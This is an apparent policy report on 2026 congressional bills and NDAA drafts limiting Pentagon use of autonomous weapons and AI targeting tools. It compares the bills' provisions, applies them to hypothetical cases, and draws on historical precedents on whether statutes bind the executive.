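Little information is public. In August 2023, an official told DefenseScoop that the Pentagon had started using the revised process, but that the details were "not unclassified". In March 2026, almost three months after the first yearly report was due, the Congressional Research Service wrote that senior officials had not publicly confirmed whether the United States had lethal autonomous weapons or was developing them. Its primer explains the reporting requirement but does not mention whether the Pentagon had complied.

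As of June 30, 2026, Basumallik and colleagues knew of no public material showing whether the Pentagon had established the steering committee by the April 1 deadline. The law doesn't require the department to tell anyone when it establishes the committee, so the lack of public material is weak evidence that it missed the deadline. Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, had asked Hegseth in March for a staff briefing on the committee within 60 days.

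The Pentagon must brief the congressional defense committees on the assessment team within 30 days of each major milestone, starting with the team's creation. It is unclear whether the team has enough people. Its leader also oversees the understaffed Responsible AI Division, and officials told the Government Accountability Office that they were unlikely to fill the division's vacancies during a reorganization, according to Military Times.

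### Whether reporting leads to limits

Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group that lobbied for the two new bodies, argues that such provisions build a foundation for responsible military AI. Basumallik and colleagues take a similar view of the three reporting duties, in which Congress adds to its earlier requirements as the issue becomes more important. The reports could help members write a better law. If they showed that the deputy secretary had waived the review only twice, Congress could restrict waivers with little effect on the military. A dozen waivers for missile interceptors would show members that a statute needed an exception for those weapons.

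But reporting can also substitute for a decision. A member who votes to require a report can claim to have acted on autonomous weapons without saying what those weapons may do, and the Pentagon can accept the requirement without giving up any of its discretion. This is close to what happened with drones, where Congress collected reports for years and never wrote a targeting standard. Congress does have practice in writing prohibitions. The same act that created the waiver notices banned the government from using certain foreign AI products, such as those of the Chinese company DeepSeek, though that was a much easier vote because it did not take a weapon away from American troops.

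The drafts of the FY2027 defense act would put requirements for autonomous weapons into law, which is some evidence that reporting helps lead to legislation. However, the drafts followed two very public events, the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic and Trump's order to rewrite the directive, which may have influenced members of Congress more than any list of approved weapons. The Center for American Progress' *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI*, published in October 2026, urged Congress to put "robust guardrails" in that act. If Congress wants to learn from the yearly reports before legislating, it can expect at most four more, including the one due at the end of December 2026.

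## The 2026 bills to write limits into law

In 2026 members of Congress introduced at least six bills that would restrict how the Pentagon uses autonomous weapons and military AI. These bills go well beyond the reports Congress already requires. The Senate Armed Services Committee put large parts of two of them into its draft of the NDAA for fiscal year 2027. Congress was still negotiating the final act in early December.

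Five of the bills came from Democratic senators. Elissa Slotkin of Michigan proposed the *AI Guardrails Act* (S. 4113), which contains three bans, according to her office's summary. Kirsten Gillibrand introduced the *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026* (S. 4656) on June 2, and Mark Kelly of Arizona introduced the *Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act of 2026* (S. 4682) two days later. On June 8, Chris Coons of Delaware and Jack Reed of Rhode Island introduced the *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act of 2026* (S. 4707), and Adam Schiff of California introduced the *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026* (S. 4697). In the House, Don Beyer, a Virginia Democrat, introduced the *Human Authority over Autonomous Weapons Act of 2026* on July 17. His Republican partner was Tom Barrett of Michigan, according to Axios' *Bipartisan lawmakers push human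 oversight of AI weapons* (2026).

### What the six bills contain

| | Slotkin | Gillibrand | Kelly | Coons-Reed | Schiff | Beyer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| What is covered | Three military uses of AI | Autonomous weapons; AI that supports lethal targeting, cyber operations or domestic analysis | Autonomous weapons and "artificial intelligence capability" | Autonomous weapons and AI capabilities | Weapons that use AI to recommend, rank or attack targets | Any use of force involving an autonomous weapon or AI-enabled system |
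| Human-judgment standard | Human involvement in lethal force | AI may not replace "accountable human judgment" | "Ultimate human responsibility" | "Appropriate levels of human judgment" | Commander's "ultimate discretion, judgment, and control" | "Human command responsibility" |
| Main exemptions | None listed | Supervised local defense; interception of surface-to-air missiles | No ban on interceptors with human supervision | Supervised defense against sudden or massed attacks; systems that are not weapons | Urgent defense against incoming munitions, if no serious injury is foreseeable; systems that are not weapons | Missile defense and other systems that intercept weapons |
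| Who may waive | None listed | Nobody; Congress can approve a banned weapon | Nobody | Under secretary for research, for the updated legal review | Nobody | Nobody |
| Notice to Congress | None listed | 15 days before first use of a category; 48 hours after in extraordinary cases | Reports and briefings twice a year | 30 days before using certain unsupervised weapons; yearly report | Reports twice a year | One report, after a year |
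| Record-keeping | None listed | Logs that allow investigation | Target data, software logic, operators' actions; incident database | Test and system data | Target data, software logic, operators' actions; incident database | Identity of the responsible commander or operator |
| Nuclear launch | Banned | Banned, along with choosing nuclear targets | Nothing | AI may not decide to launch | A human must stay in the decision | Nothing |
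| Domestic surveillance | Mass surveillance banned | Tracking, scoring and profiling mostly banned | Nothing | Warrantless tracking banned, but lawful activities exempt | Tracking, profiling and some data purchases banned | Nothing |

All six bills apply to the Defense Department or the armed forces, so CIA drones would stay outside the rules on weapons.

Under the standard in Kelly's bill, a commander or operator must be able to understand how the weapon will operate, supervise it or stop its use of force, and make sure it complies with the law. But the duty to provide for supervision and intervention applies only "when appropriate given system design", and the design requirements as a whole apply "to the maximum extent practicable". A company that built a munition without a radio link could argue that its design makes intervention inappropriate.

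The Coons-Reed bill defines two "levels of human judgment", which are really levels of risk. A Level 1 weapon poses little or no danger to life if it fails, and a Level 2 weapon poses moderate to high danger. The bill does not require more human involvement for Level 2 weapons, and both levels go through the same review. It weakens the directive's review by replacing the panel of three senior officials with the under secretary for research and engineering, currently Emil Michael, who must consult the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs before fielding. But it is stricter than the directive about how long approvals last, because each would expire after three years even if the weapon had not changed.

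Schiff's bill keeps the directive's panel of senior officials and closes some gaps in its review requirement. A semi-autonomous weapon would be exempt from review only if it could not operate autonomously, so a drone with an unused autonomous mode would need approval. A defensive gun guarding a base in a densely populated area would also need approval.

However, the bill appears to contain a drafting mistake. It exempts "autonomous or semi-autonomous systems that are not weapon systems" from most of its requirements, including the bans on surveillance. Directive 3000.09 has a similar exclusion, which makes sense because the directive regulates only weapons. In Schiff's bill, the exclusion could exempt the software that the surveillance bans are meant to cover.

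The surveillance ban in Coons-Reed has a different weakness. It covers tracking people in the United States without a warrant, "except for activities conducted in accordance with applicable provisions of law". The Pentagon could therefore continue any tracking that is already legal, which may include analyzing location data bought from companies. Gillibrand's bill addresses this by barring the use of AI on commercial data when the main purpose is to get around legal protections.

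Only Gillibrand's bill would keep AI out of choosing nuclear targets. Without that limit, a president who personally made the launch decision might still be choosing within minutes from options that software had prepared.

### The Senate and House versions of the defense act

The Senate committee finished its draft, S. 4784, on June 10. According to the Arms Control Association, the Republican majority accepted text that largely follows the Coons-Reed bill and includes substantial portions of Kelly's. The draft requires both "appropriate levels of human judgment" and "ultimate human responsibility". The military would need ways to supervise a weapon, stop it and take manual control, and would have to keep records of how targets were selected. The draft would also write the existing review process into law and create a database of failures and near misses.

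The committee's nuclear clause prohibits using AI or autonomous technology for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon, which is much stronger than the "should not" statement Congress passed in 2024. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Fears Lead to Proposed Ban on AI Killer Robots, Spying* (2026) reported that the draft would also ban using the technology to monitor, track, profile or target individuals in the United States. The Arms Control Association found this protection less specific than those in the other Democratic senators' proposals.

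The same draft adopts the Coons-Reed goal that the Pentagon "maximize uses" of autonomy and AI. It relies on the department's director of operational test and evaluation to check that systems work as expected against adversaries who adapt, but the administration's budget request would cut that office's funding by two-thirds. If Congress accepted the cut, the office would have to test more systems with far fewer people.

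The House text mainly orders the Pentagon to update its own policy. It also calls for guidelines on decision-support systems and would extend Directive 3000.09 to mission planning. Two other provisions would set up a program for reporting AI incidents and vulnerabilities and a framework for deploying new AI models faster, according to MeriTalk's *House Armed Services Committee Advances $1.15T Defense Bill After Marathon Markup*.

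The House version deals more directly with targeting software than the Senate version does, but it lets the department decide what the limits are. The Senate version would put limits into statute, though several are loosely worded. Since both chambers want some form of incident reporting, that provision has a good chance of surviving the negotiations.

### A swarm that picks its targets after launch

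Suppose an Army brigade launches 30 armed drones toward a valley where it expects enemy armored vehicles. The commander has limited the attack to a marked area and to one hour. The drones share sensor data and divide the vehicles among themselves. Operators can call off the attack while the radio link works, but the enemy may jam it.

Slotkin's bill would probably allow this. It bans lethal autonomous weapons "without human involvement", and her office says that humans should set the "left and right parameters" for lethal force. The commander has arguably done so by setting the area and the time.

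Gillibrand's bill would by default bar the Pentagon from developing, buying, fielding or employing the swarm, because an attack on a valley is not local defense. The defense secretary could ask Congress for permission, explaining why a weapon with more human control could not do the job. To grant it, Congress would have to pass a joint resolution naming the system and its mission. Committees would get 20 days and Senate debate would be limited to ten hours, but the bill sets no deadline for a House floor vote. Approval would last three years.

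Under Kelly's bill, the Army could not field the swarm until a separate team had tried to jam, spoof and manipulate it and the director of operational test and evaluation had then certified it. The certification would have to cover ultimate human responsibility. The director could still approve a version with no radio link, because the bill allows so much leeway in a weapon's design.

Coons-Reed would require personnel to "consistently monitor" autonomous weapons that use AI and to keep a way to turn them off. A weapon designed to keep attacking after it loses contact would need a special exception. The secretary would have to find the weapon safer and more reliable for its intended use than approved alternatives under continuous human supervision, then notify the defense committees. Any of those committees could block the exception by objecting within 30 days.

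This test is easier to pass than it looks, because a drone that depends on a human is almost inevitably unreliable where the enemy jams radio signals. Courts may also strike down the committees' power to object, because the Supreme Court held in 1983 that Congress cannot override executive decisions without passing a law.

Schiff's bill deals directly with jamming by barring an uncrewed weapon that has lost contact from selecting and attacking targets that an authorized operator has not already selected. A jammed drone could finish an attack on a tank that the operator had picked but could not look for another one. The Pentagon might argue that choosing "armored vehicles" in advance is enough, since the clause also mentions general classes of targets, but that reading would defeat most of the clause's purpose.

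For lethal uses, Beyer's bill accepts "human oversight, approval, or a human-in-the-loop", and oversight alone could mean watching a screen. For five years, a stricter provision would also require a commander or operator to verify any target with a source or data "not exclusively generated by artificial intelligence". If someone had to do that for each vehicle after the drones found it, the swarm would lose most of its speed. The bill does not specify when the check must happen, so the Army could argue that a reconnaissance photograph taken before the launch was enough.

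The Senate committee's draft would allow a supervised swarm after review. Whether the Army could use an unsupervised one would depend on how much of Kelly's qualifying language and the Coons-Reed exception made it into the final act. The House version would leave the swarm under Directive 3000.09, which requires two senior approvals. The Pentagon could change that requirement when it rewrites the directive.

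### A model that ranks targets for an officer

Suppose an intelligence officer gives a general-purpose AI model intercepted calls, satellite images and reports on drone video. The model returns a ranked list of 40 buildings that it classifies as enemy command posts. The officer approves the top five, and pilots bomb them. No autonomous weapon is involved, and a human has approved every target.

Gillibrand's bill covers this case, since it lists "target recommendation for lethal operations" among its high-consequence uses. A senior official would have to approve the use in writing after testing and legal review, and Congress would normally get 15 days' notice. The responsible officer would need access to the information behind the ranking, "to the extent technically feasible", and the ability to stop using the model. The model's supplier would have to report newly discovered dangerous behavior,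 such as deception or evasion of safeguards, within seven days.

The notice requirement applies only to the first deployment of a *category* of AI application. If the Pentagon replaced the underlying model a few months later, it could argue that the category was the same and no new notice was due. That matters for frontier AI because a new model can behave quite differently from the old one while doing the same job.

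Beyer's bill also covers the ranking model, because an air strike based on its list would be a use of force "involving" an AI-enabled system. For the first five years, the officer would have to check each building against a source that was not purely AI-generated. This requirement is useful because an officer could otherwise confirm the list by querying the same model again. It would still miss some mistakes, since an outdated human-made record, like the one reportedly behind the strike on the Iranian girls' school, could satisfy the check and be wrong. The bill also does not define "AI-enabled system", so its requirements might extend to ordinary software with a small AI component.

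Kelly's general requirement covers any "artificial intelligence capability" that the Pentagon operates, including the model. The military would have to keep records of target selection as far as practicable, and the incident database would include cases where AI selected the wrong target, even if nobody attacked it. But the certification applies only to autonomous weapons, and much of the detailed wording refers to "the weapon system", which doesn't describe a language model well.

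Coons-Reed requires a review of AI capabilities as well as weapons, but its exceptions include systems "that are not weapon systems", so the Pentagon could argue that the model is exempt. That reading is probably wrong, because it would cancel much of what the bill requires for AI capabilities. Even if the bill covers the model, the risk levels for AI capabilities concern privacy, data and the department's mission, and do not mention civilians killed because of a bad recommendation.

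Schiff's bill would mostly not apply to this case. It covers AI that recommends targets only when the AI is part of a weapon system, and it exempts systems whose sole purpose is to identify potential targets. The model's use could still appear in the twice-yearly reports to Congress, which must cover significant operational uses of AI. Slotkin's lethal-force ban would not apply either, because the officer made the decision.

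Gillibrand's, Kelly's and Beyer's bills therefore cover the ranking model, and Coons-Reed probably does. The House version of the defense act also covers it through its guidelines for decision-support systems, but only as an internal rule. If the final act keeps both the Senate's language and the Coons-Reed exception for systems that are not weapons, the Pentagon and Congress could dispute whether the act covers the most common military use of frontier AI.

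### Objections to the bills

Most of these bills have no general waiver, which critics of codification could otherwise cite as a reason a ban would achieve little. The deputy secretary can waive the review required by the directive, but that power would not excuse the department from a review required by statute. However, Coons-Reed lets the under secretary for research and engineering "temporarily" waive the updated legal review before fielding, in response to a real-world conflict or for a "compelling national interest". The waiver can last "for longer than one year", with no upper limit. The drafters may have meant "no longer than one year", and Congress could fix this by changing a word or two. Phrases such as "to the maximum extent practicable" are more worrying than waivers, because an official can rely on them without signing anything or notifying anyone.

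The complaint that "human judgment" remains undefined is mostly fair. If Congress wrote the phrase into law without defining it, the Pentagon would define it, possibly in the directive it is now rewriting. The sponsors can rightly reply that no single definition would suit both a missile interceptor and a model that ranks buildings, but Congress can avoid that problem by requiring specific actions instead. An auditor can check whether an officer consulted a second source or whether a weapon had a geographic limit much more easily than whether the officer's judgment was "appropriate".

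Supporters of flexible rules also worry that a statute will be out of date before Congress can amend it. Michael's example of space-based interceptors shows how this could happen. Gillibrand's exceptions cover local defense and, oddly, the interception of surface-to-air missiles, but a system defending the whole country from orbit may not fit either, so it would probably need its own joint resolution. Coons-Reed handles this better by exempting supervised defense against sudden attacks, whether or not it is local, and Beyer exempts all missile defense. Schiff's bill is rigid in a different way, since it ties the Pentagon to ethical principles and an AI plan as they stood on January 1, 2025.

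Field (2026), in *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA*, finds the Senate "at times" more rigid than the House on defense innovation in general. Some rigidity is the reason for passing a statute. Beyer's bill offers a compromise by letting the requirement to check targets against another source lapse after five years unless Congress renews it. It would also have the Pentagon report how often the new rules prevented or delayed the use of force, which would give Congress evidence for deciding whether to renew the requirement.

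The argument about losing ground to China applies most strongly to Gillibrand's bill. The ban covers development as well as use, so the Pentagon might not have a prototype ready if China fielded an autonomous swarm first. Allowing development and testing but keeping the ban on fielding would reduce this risk. The argument is weaker against the other bills. Coons-Reed even makes it official policy to use AI more, and Slotkin's summary likewise calls for the military to adopt AI "at speed and at scale". Limits on domestic surveillance would do little to weaken American forces in a war with China.

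Limits may also help the United States work with allies. Zaza Tsotniashvili told Small Wars Journal that Congress was responding to public and allied concern that the country could be legally and ethically exposed if autonomous systems killed civilians and no human had clearly made the decision. Naming a commander and keeping a record of the strike would help address that concern, whatever China does.

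### Progress in Congress

The House Armed Services Committee approved its version of the defense act 44 to 12 on June 4, with support from several Democrats. The bill had become much more partisan by the time the full House voted on July 22. It passed 219 to 206, with only six Democrats in favor and seven Republicans against, according to MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate*.

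In the Senate, a July 14 motion to move toward debate on the bill failed 50 to 46, short of the 60 votes it needed. Democrats voted against it, and their leader, Chuck Schumer, cited Trump's military actions involving Iran and the bill's overall cost. The party included senators who had written the bill's AI provisions, but its reasons for holding up the bill had little to do with AI. LegiScan's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) lists another motion to take up the bill on July 27.

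Negotiators still worked on a compromise and were close to one by early December. On December 3 the Senate majority leader, John Thune, began the process for a vote on a larger package that would fund the government past December 11 and could include the defense act. Thune said the act had "come together" well enough to pass and that the text might appear that weekend (Richman 2026, *Thune Kicks Off Process For Senate Vote On Megabill*). No final text appeared to be public as of December 5, so it was unclear which AI provisions had survived.

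The main reported obstacle is still the war with Iran. Senator Tammy Duckworth, an Illinois Democrat, wants to cut off money for offensive operations unless Congress authorizes them. Susan Collins, the Republican chair of the Senate Appropriations Committee, is open to "reasonable restrictions". But Tom Cole, her House counterpart, told Jewish Insider that he would not support any measure the president opposes (*Senate Democrats to present proposal to end Iran war funding*, 2026).

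If Congress does not finish before the new one convenes on January 3, 2027, the defense act and all six separate bills will expire, and members will have to reintroduce them. Democrats will then control both chambers, by what The Legal 500 calls wide margins, and could write stricter limits, but they would still have to avoid or override a veto by Trump. The Senate draft is weaker than some Democrats want, but Republicans on the committee have already accepted it, which could make it harder for Trump to reject.

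## What makes a statute bind the executive

Even if Congress enacts the Senate's limits on autonomous weapons, the Pentagon might not follow them. Presidents have gone against national security statutes before, usually after a government lawyer advised that they could. Clear wording, control of funding, and officials' fear of prosecution all help ensure that the executive obeys a statute.

### Where a statute gets its force

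The leading case on presidents who act without Congress arose in 1952, during the Korean War, when President Harry Truman seized the country's steel mills to keep them running through a labor dispute. The Supreme Court ruled that neither Congress nor the Constitution had given him that power, according to the National Constitution Center's *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*.

Lawyers now rely less on the Court's main opinion in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Company v. Sawyer* than on Justice Robert Jackson's concurring opinion, which sorts presidential acts into three categories. A president's power is greatest when Congress has authorized the act. If Congress has neither authorized nor forbidden it, he is in a "zone of twilight", where congressional silence may in practice invite him to act. If he defies Congress, his power is "at its lowest ebb", and a court can uphold the act only by finding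 that the Constitution puts the matter beyond Congress's control. Truman fell into the third category because Congress had provided other ways to take over property and he had used none of them.

The Pentagon's use of autonomous weapons now falls somewhere between the first two categories, since Congress pays for the weapons and asks for reports but has not said what the weapons may do. If Congress clearly banned a use, a president who defied the ban would fall into the category where presidential power is weakest. A duty to use "appropriate" judgment might not have that effect, because the president could claim to be complying.

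Jackson's opinion supports limits on weapons less strongly than limits on seizing steel mills. He would have allowed a president "the widest latitude of interpretation" in commanding forces against the outside world. But he also wrote that only Congress can provide an army to command, and that its power to make rules for the armed forces may to some extent reach "even command functions". A ban on buying munitions that find and attack targets without human supervision would therefore probably be more likely to survive a court challenge than a rule on when a commander must call off an attack.

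Congress is in its strongest position when it controls money. In 1973 it cut off funds for combat in Indochina after August 15, and the American bombing of Cambodia stopped that day. Federal law also makes it a crime to knowingly spend money that Congress has not provided, which gives budget officials a personal reason to object. This fails when the executive finds other money. In the 1980s Congress barred intelligence agencies from funding the Contras, a rebel force in Nicaragua, but President Ronald Reagan's staff kept the rebels supplied with foreign donations and profits from the secret arms sales to Iran. Software poses a different problem, because once the Pentagon has licensed an AI model, putting it to one more use may cost almost nothing. A funding ban would therefore have to cover the salaries of the people using it.

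Criminal penalties mostly affect officials below the president. Prosecutors work for the executive and rarely charge people who followed its legal advice, but an official can't be sure what the next administration's prosecutors will do. A person must show an injury to sue, but someone on a secret list usually doesn't know they are on it. Inspectors general, who investigate misconduct within their agencies, can read the classified files, but they normally report after the fact and the president can remove them, as Trump did with about 17 in January 2025.

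### The votes needed to stop a known use

Congress could once control the powers it gave the executive more easily, by writing into a statute that either chamber alone could cancel a particular decision. The Supreme Court ended this practice, known as the one-house veto, in *INS v. Chadha* (1983).

In 1974 an immigration judge suspended the deportation of Jagdish Rai Chadha, who had overstayed his student visa, because it would cause him extreme hardship. In December 1975 the House of Representatives reversed that decision, along with the suspensions granted to five other people. It did so without debate or a recorded vote, and members had no printed copy of the resolution. The Supreme Court ruled 7 to 2 that the House had in effect made law, which it could not do alone. Justice Byron White dissented because he thought modern government needed more flexible ways to balance power, according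 to Teaching American History's *Immigration and Naturalization Service v. Chadha*.

The Court struck down only the veto and left the executive's power to suspend deportations in place. If courts did the same to the committee veto in the Coons-Reed bill, the defense secretary would keep the power to approve an unsupervised weapon.

Suppose that in 2027 the Pentagon notifies Congress that it has started using such a weapon, and most members object. The table shows how many votes they would need to stop its use if every member voted.

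| Route | House (435 members) | Senate (100 members) |
|---|---|---|
| One-house veto, before 1983 | 218, or the Senate alone | 51, or the House alone |
| New statute that the president signs | 218 | 51, but usually 60 to end debate |
| New statute over a veto | 290 | 67 |
| Refusing approval, if a statute already requires it | 218, or the Senate alone | 51, or the House alone |

A president who wants to keep the weapon needs only 146 representatives or 34 senators, about 6 percent of Congress, to sustain a veto.

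Recent votes fell far short of the two-thirds needed to override a veto. The Venezuela resolution that advanced in the Senate in January 2026 got 52 votes. With 99 senators voting, an override would have needed 66. In May 2019, 53 senators voted to override Trump's veto of a resolution to end American support for the war in Yemen, 13 too few. The only veto Congress overrode in Trump's first term was of the defense authorization act for fiscal year 2021. Members of both parties wanted the rest of that act, so a limit has a better chance of surviving a veto in a large defense bill than on its own.

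Congress can also ban a use of AI until lawmakers vote to approve it, as Senator Gillibrand's bill would do for many autonomous weapons. Opponents in either chamber could then block a weapon by voting it down or preventing a vote. This is compatible with *Chadha* because each approval would itself be a law. However, the original ban would be hard to enact if the president opposed it.

### Signing statements and legal opinions

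A president who dislikes one clause of a bill can sign the bill and object to the clause in a *signing statement*. The president can use the statement to tell officials how to read the law, but it doesn't change the law. In December 2005, George W. Bush signed a ban on cruel treatment of detainees and wrote that he would interpret it consistently with his authority as commander in chief. He did not say which treatment he might order despite the ban, so Congress had no specific claim to challenge.

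A legal opinion from the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, which has about two dozen lawyers, is the more powerful instrument. The rest of the executive branch generally treats the office's opinions as binding. Much of the office's national security work stays secret, according to a Washington Post report quoted in Political Wire's *Small Justice Office Approves Trump’s Power Grabs* (2026). An official who relies on such an opinion is very hard to prosecute, so the office can remove much of a criminal penalty's deterrent effect.

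Even a published opinion can set aside an entire statute. In April 2026 the office concluded that the Presidential Records Act, which requires presidents to hand over their official documents when they leave, is unconstitutional and that Trump "need not further comply" with it. A watchdog group's president says in CNN's *Trump’s DOJ tells Trump he can hold onto government docs* that no earlier president had taken that position. In August the office advised that a president can keep conversations with private advisers about official decisions confidential, according to Talking Points Memo's *Dems Sound the Alarm Over Trump DOJ’s Attempt to Block Oversight*. If the head of an AI company advised the president on military uses of its models, that reasoning could keep the advice from a congressional investigation.

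Lawyers can also narrow a statute without calling it unconstitutional. A law still bans TikTok from government devices, but in July 2026 government lawyers cleared the app, Techdirt reported. Its former owner, the Chinese company ByteDance, had by then reduced its stake in the American version to 19.9 percent. The lawyers had a reasonable argument that a minority stake is not ownership. But the ban covers TikTok by name as well as later services from ByteDance, so their decision to clear the app is hard to reconcile with the text.

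Opponents can challenge the office's legal opinions only if they know about them. Courts have struck down some of the actions that the office approved in public opinions, but judges may decline to hear a case, as they did in most of the drone lawsuits.

### Interrogation

Of the three restraints examined here, only the limits on interrogation moved through every kind of instrument, from an army manual to a statute covering nearly the whole government.

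The Army Field Manual on interrogation sets out how soldiers may question prisoners. The current edition, from 2006, lists 19 approaches based on rapport and incentives, and it forbids most of the CIA's "enhanced interrogation techniques", according to Human Rights First's *Fact Sheet* (2015). Earlier editions also ruled out abuse, but the Pentagon could depart from its own manual. In December 2002 Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld approved harsher methods for the prison at Guantánamo Bay, then withdrew them six weeks later. The manual did not bind the CIA. In August 2002 the Office of Legal Counsel secretly advised that the agency could use waterboarding, which makes a prisoner feel he is drowning, without violating the criminal law against torture.

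The public learned of the abuse mainly through leaks. In the spring of 2004 news organizations published photographs of soldiers abusing prisoners at Abu Ghraib in Iraq, and weeks later the press obtained the office's narrow definition of torture.

Congress responded with the Detainee Treatment Act of 2005. Bush had threatened a veto, but the Senate had backed the measure 90 to 9, far more than the two-thirds needed to override one. The act banned cruel, inhuman and degrading treatment by any agency, but it limited only the Pentagon's interrogations to techniques in the field manual. The manual did not bind the CIA, so in 2007 the Office of Legal Counsel could still advise that the agency was free to use several harsh techniques, including prolonged sleep deprivation. Congress passed a bill in 2008 to hold the CIA to the manual, but Bush vetoed it. The House vote to override the veto was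 225 to 188, 51 votes short of two-thirds.

| Instrument | Whose interrogations had to follow the manual | Who could lift the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Army Field Manual | The Army's | The Pentagon |
| Detainee Treatment Act, 2005 | The Pentagon's | Congress |
| Obama's executive order, January 2009 | Every agency's, in armed conflict | Any president |
| Defense act for fiscal year 2016 | Almost every agency's, in armed conflict | Congress |

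A supporter of the last step told the Senate that Obama's order was a matter of policy and that the amendment "places that restriction in law", according to the text kept by the Federation of American Scientists. The U.S. Code's *Limitation on interrogation techniques* exempts the FBI and the Department of Homeland Security. It also refers to the 2015 manual "or any similar successor", so the Pentagon can still revise the manual if the new version is similar.

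An article in Lawfare considered how the Trump administration might loosen the rule and concluded that much would depend on who led the government's legal offices. But it noted that the manual must remain public, which would make it hard to hide new methods in a classified annex. Codification also preserved some disputed methods. A United Nations committee had criticized an appendix that lets interrogators limit prisoners to four hours' sleep and isolate them with goggles and earmuffs. According to the Juneau Empire's *Torture is illegal, but there’s the issue of Appendix M*, the State Department replied that the rules did not permit abuse.

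The executive branch appears to have obeyed the statute, but the law has not yet been tested against an agency that wanted to break it. Trump had campaigned on bringing back waterboarding, and in January 2017 the press published a draft order to reconsider secret CIA prisons. He never signed it, and there is no public evidence that the CIA resumed its old methods. However, the CIA had last used waterboarding in 2003 and closed its prisons before the statute passed, and Trump's first defense secretary, James Mattis, opposed torture.

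The statutes also did not lead to punishment for the earlier program. The 2005 act gave interrogators a defense if they had relied in good faith on legal advice. In 2006 Congress extended that defense to certain war-crimes charges for acts dating back to September 11, 2001, according to a note in the U.S. Code.

### Surveillance

The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978, or FISA, already had safeguards that the early interrogation rules lacked. It required the government to get an order from the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court before wiretapping people in the United States, made unauthorized wiretapping a crime, and let victims sue. Congress also provided for wartime, allowing 15 days of surveillance without a court order after a declaration of war.

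In October 2001, President Bush secretly authorized the National Security Agency (NSA) to intercept some international communications of people in the United States without court orders. The main account of what followed is the *Unclassified Report on the President's Surveillance Program* (2009), which Congress ordered from the inspectors general of five agencies.

The White House initially let only three Justice Department officials outside the FBI know about the program. One was John Yoo of the Office of Legal Counsel, who wrote the opinions supporting it without his supervisor's knowledge. Yoo argued that FISA could not restrict the president's power to conduct warrantless searches for national security. He mentioned neither *Youngstown* nor the 15-day rule. The Justice Department Office of the Inspector General (2016) released a passage in which he applied the same constitutional argument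 to FISA's civil and criminal penalties.

Bush had to renew the program about every 45 days, but this was a weak check. Before each renewal, intelligence officials assessed the terrorist threat in what some of them called the "scary memos". The inspectors general found that no CIA director ever refused to sign one.

Congressional briefings did not stop the program either. The NSA gave about 49 briefings to members and staff, 17 of them before the press revealed the program. Michael Hayden, the agency's former director, said nobody at the briefings ever suggested ending it. White House officials similarly said congressional leaders had agreed at a March 2004 meeting that the program should continue, but some Democratic leaders later disputed this. Secrecy limited what those leaders could say in public.

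New lawyers inside the executive branch resisted the program after reading Yoo's opinions. Jack Goldsmith, who took over the Office of Legal Counsel in October 2003, and his colleague Patrick Philbin concluded that parts of the program had no legal basis. On March 10, 2004, two White House officials took the renewal papers to Attorney General John Ashcroft's hospital bed. He refused to approve them and told the visitors that his deputy, James Comey, was acting in his place. Bush renewed the program the next day without the Justice Department, asserting that his power as commander in chief overrode FISA. Comey and the FBI director, Robert Mueller, prepared to resign. In a draft letter, Mueller cited "the plain language of the FISA statute". A week later, Bush agreed to change some activities and stop others.

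FISA's clear text helped these officials, but it did not restore the requirement for a court order. Goldsmith and Philbin wrote a new opinion that based the wiretaps on the 2001 authorization for military force, and the wiretapping continued. The New York Times exposed it in December 2005, and the government moved it under court orders only in January 2007. In 2008, Congress amended FISA to allow even broader interception of international communications than the part of the program Bush had acknowledged, and to protect telephone companies from lawsuits over their help. But the amendments also ruled out the argument Goldsmith and Philbin had used. Under the U.S. Code, only an "express statutory authorization" can now create another exception to FISA's procedures, and a general permission to use force would not qualify.

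Victims had little success in court, even though FISA gave them a right to damages. The Al-Haramain Islamic Foundation, a charity in Oregon, had unusual evidence because the government had accidentally given it a classified document about the surveillance. A trial court awarded $40,800 in damages and $2.5 million in legal costs, according to JURIST's *Ninth Circuit dismisses Islamic charity wiretapping suit* (2012). The Ninth Circuit overturned the award in *Al-Haramain Islamic Foundation v. Barack Obama* (2012) because Congress had not explicitly waived the government's immunity from such suits. It also upheld the dismissal of the claims against Mueller personally. Congress raised the minimum damages in 2024, but FISA's damages section still contains no such waiver. A statute on military AI would need an explicit waiver if Congress wanted injured people to collect damages from the government.

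### Assassination

The United States bans assassination by executive order, not by statute. In 1975 a Senate committee led by Frank Church investigated plots against foreign leaders, including Fidel Castro of Cuba, and recommended making assassination a crime. President Gerald Ford's administration found the proposed law too restrictive and issued an executive order in 1976 to prevent its passage, according to Just Security's *Khamenei’s Killing and the Perilous Death of the Assassination Ban* (2026). Ford did say publicly that he would support a law against killing foreign officials in peacetime, but Congress never passed one.

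Ford's order banned "political assassination". Jimmy Carter dropped the word "political" in 1978, and Reagan kept Carter's wording in the 1981 order that still applies. The Congressional Research Service's *Assassination Ban and E.O. 12333* (2002) points out that none of the three orders defined assassination.

Presidents have not needed to revoke the ban on assassination, because their lawyers kept finding exceptions. After American aircraft bombed Libyan leader Muammar Qaddafi's compound in 1986, officials argued that they had attacked a command center and that self-defense was not assassination. In 1989 an Army lawyer, Hays Parks, applied the self-defense argument to terrorists. Around the same time, the Justice Department decided that the CIA could help coup plotters who might kill a leader, as long as American officials did not know they intended to. After September 11, government lawyers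 argued that the ban did not apply in wartime, according to The Foreign Service Journal (2017).

On February 28, 2026, the United States and Israel opened their war on Iran with strikes that killed its supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. Just Security cites reports that the CIA had located a gathering of Iranian leaders, which allowed Israel to carry out the strike. Reagan's order also forbids intelligence agencies to take part indirectly in assassinations, so Israel's role does not by itself settle whether the United States complied. Marko Milanovic and Michael Schmitt argued in an earlier article that Khamenei was a lawful target and that calling his death an assassination misses the point. Even if they are right about the law of war, Khamenei died in the opening attack, so a wartime exception that covers his killing would let a president suspend the assassination ban by starting a war.

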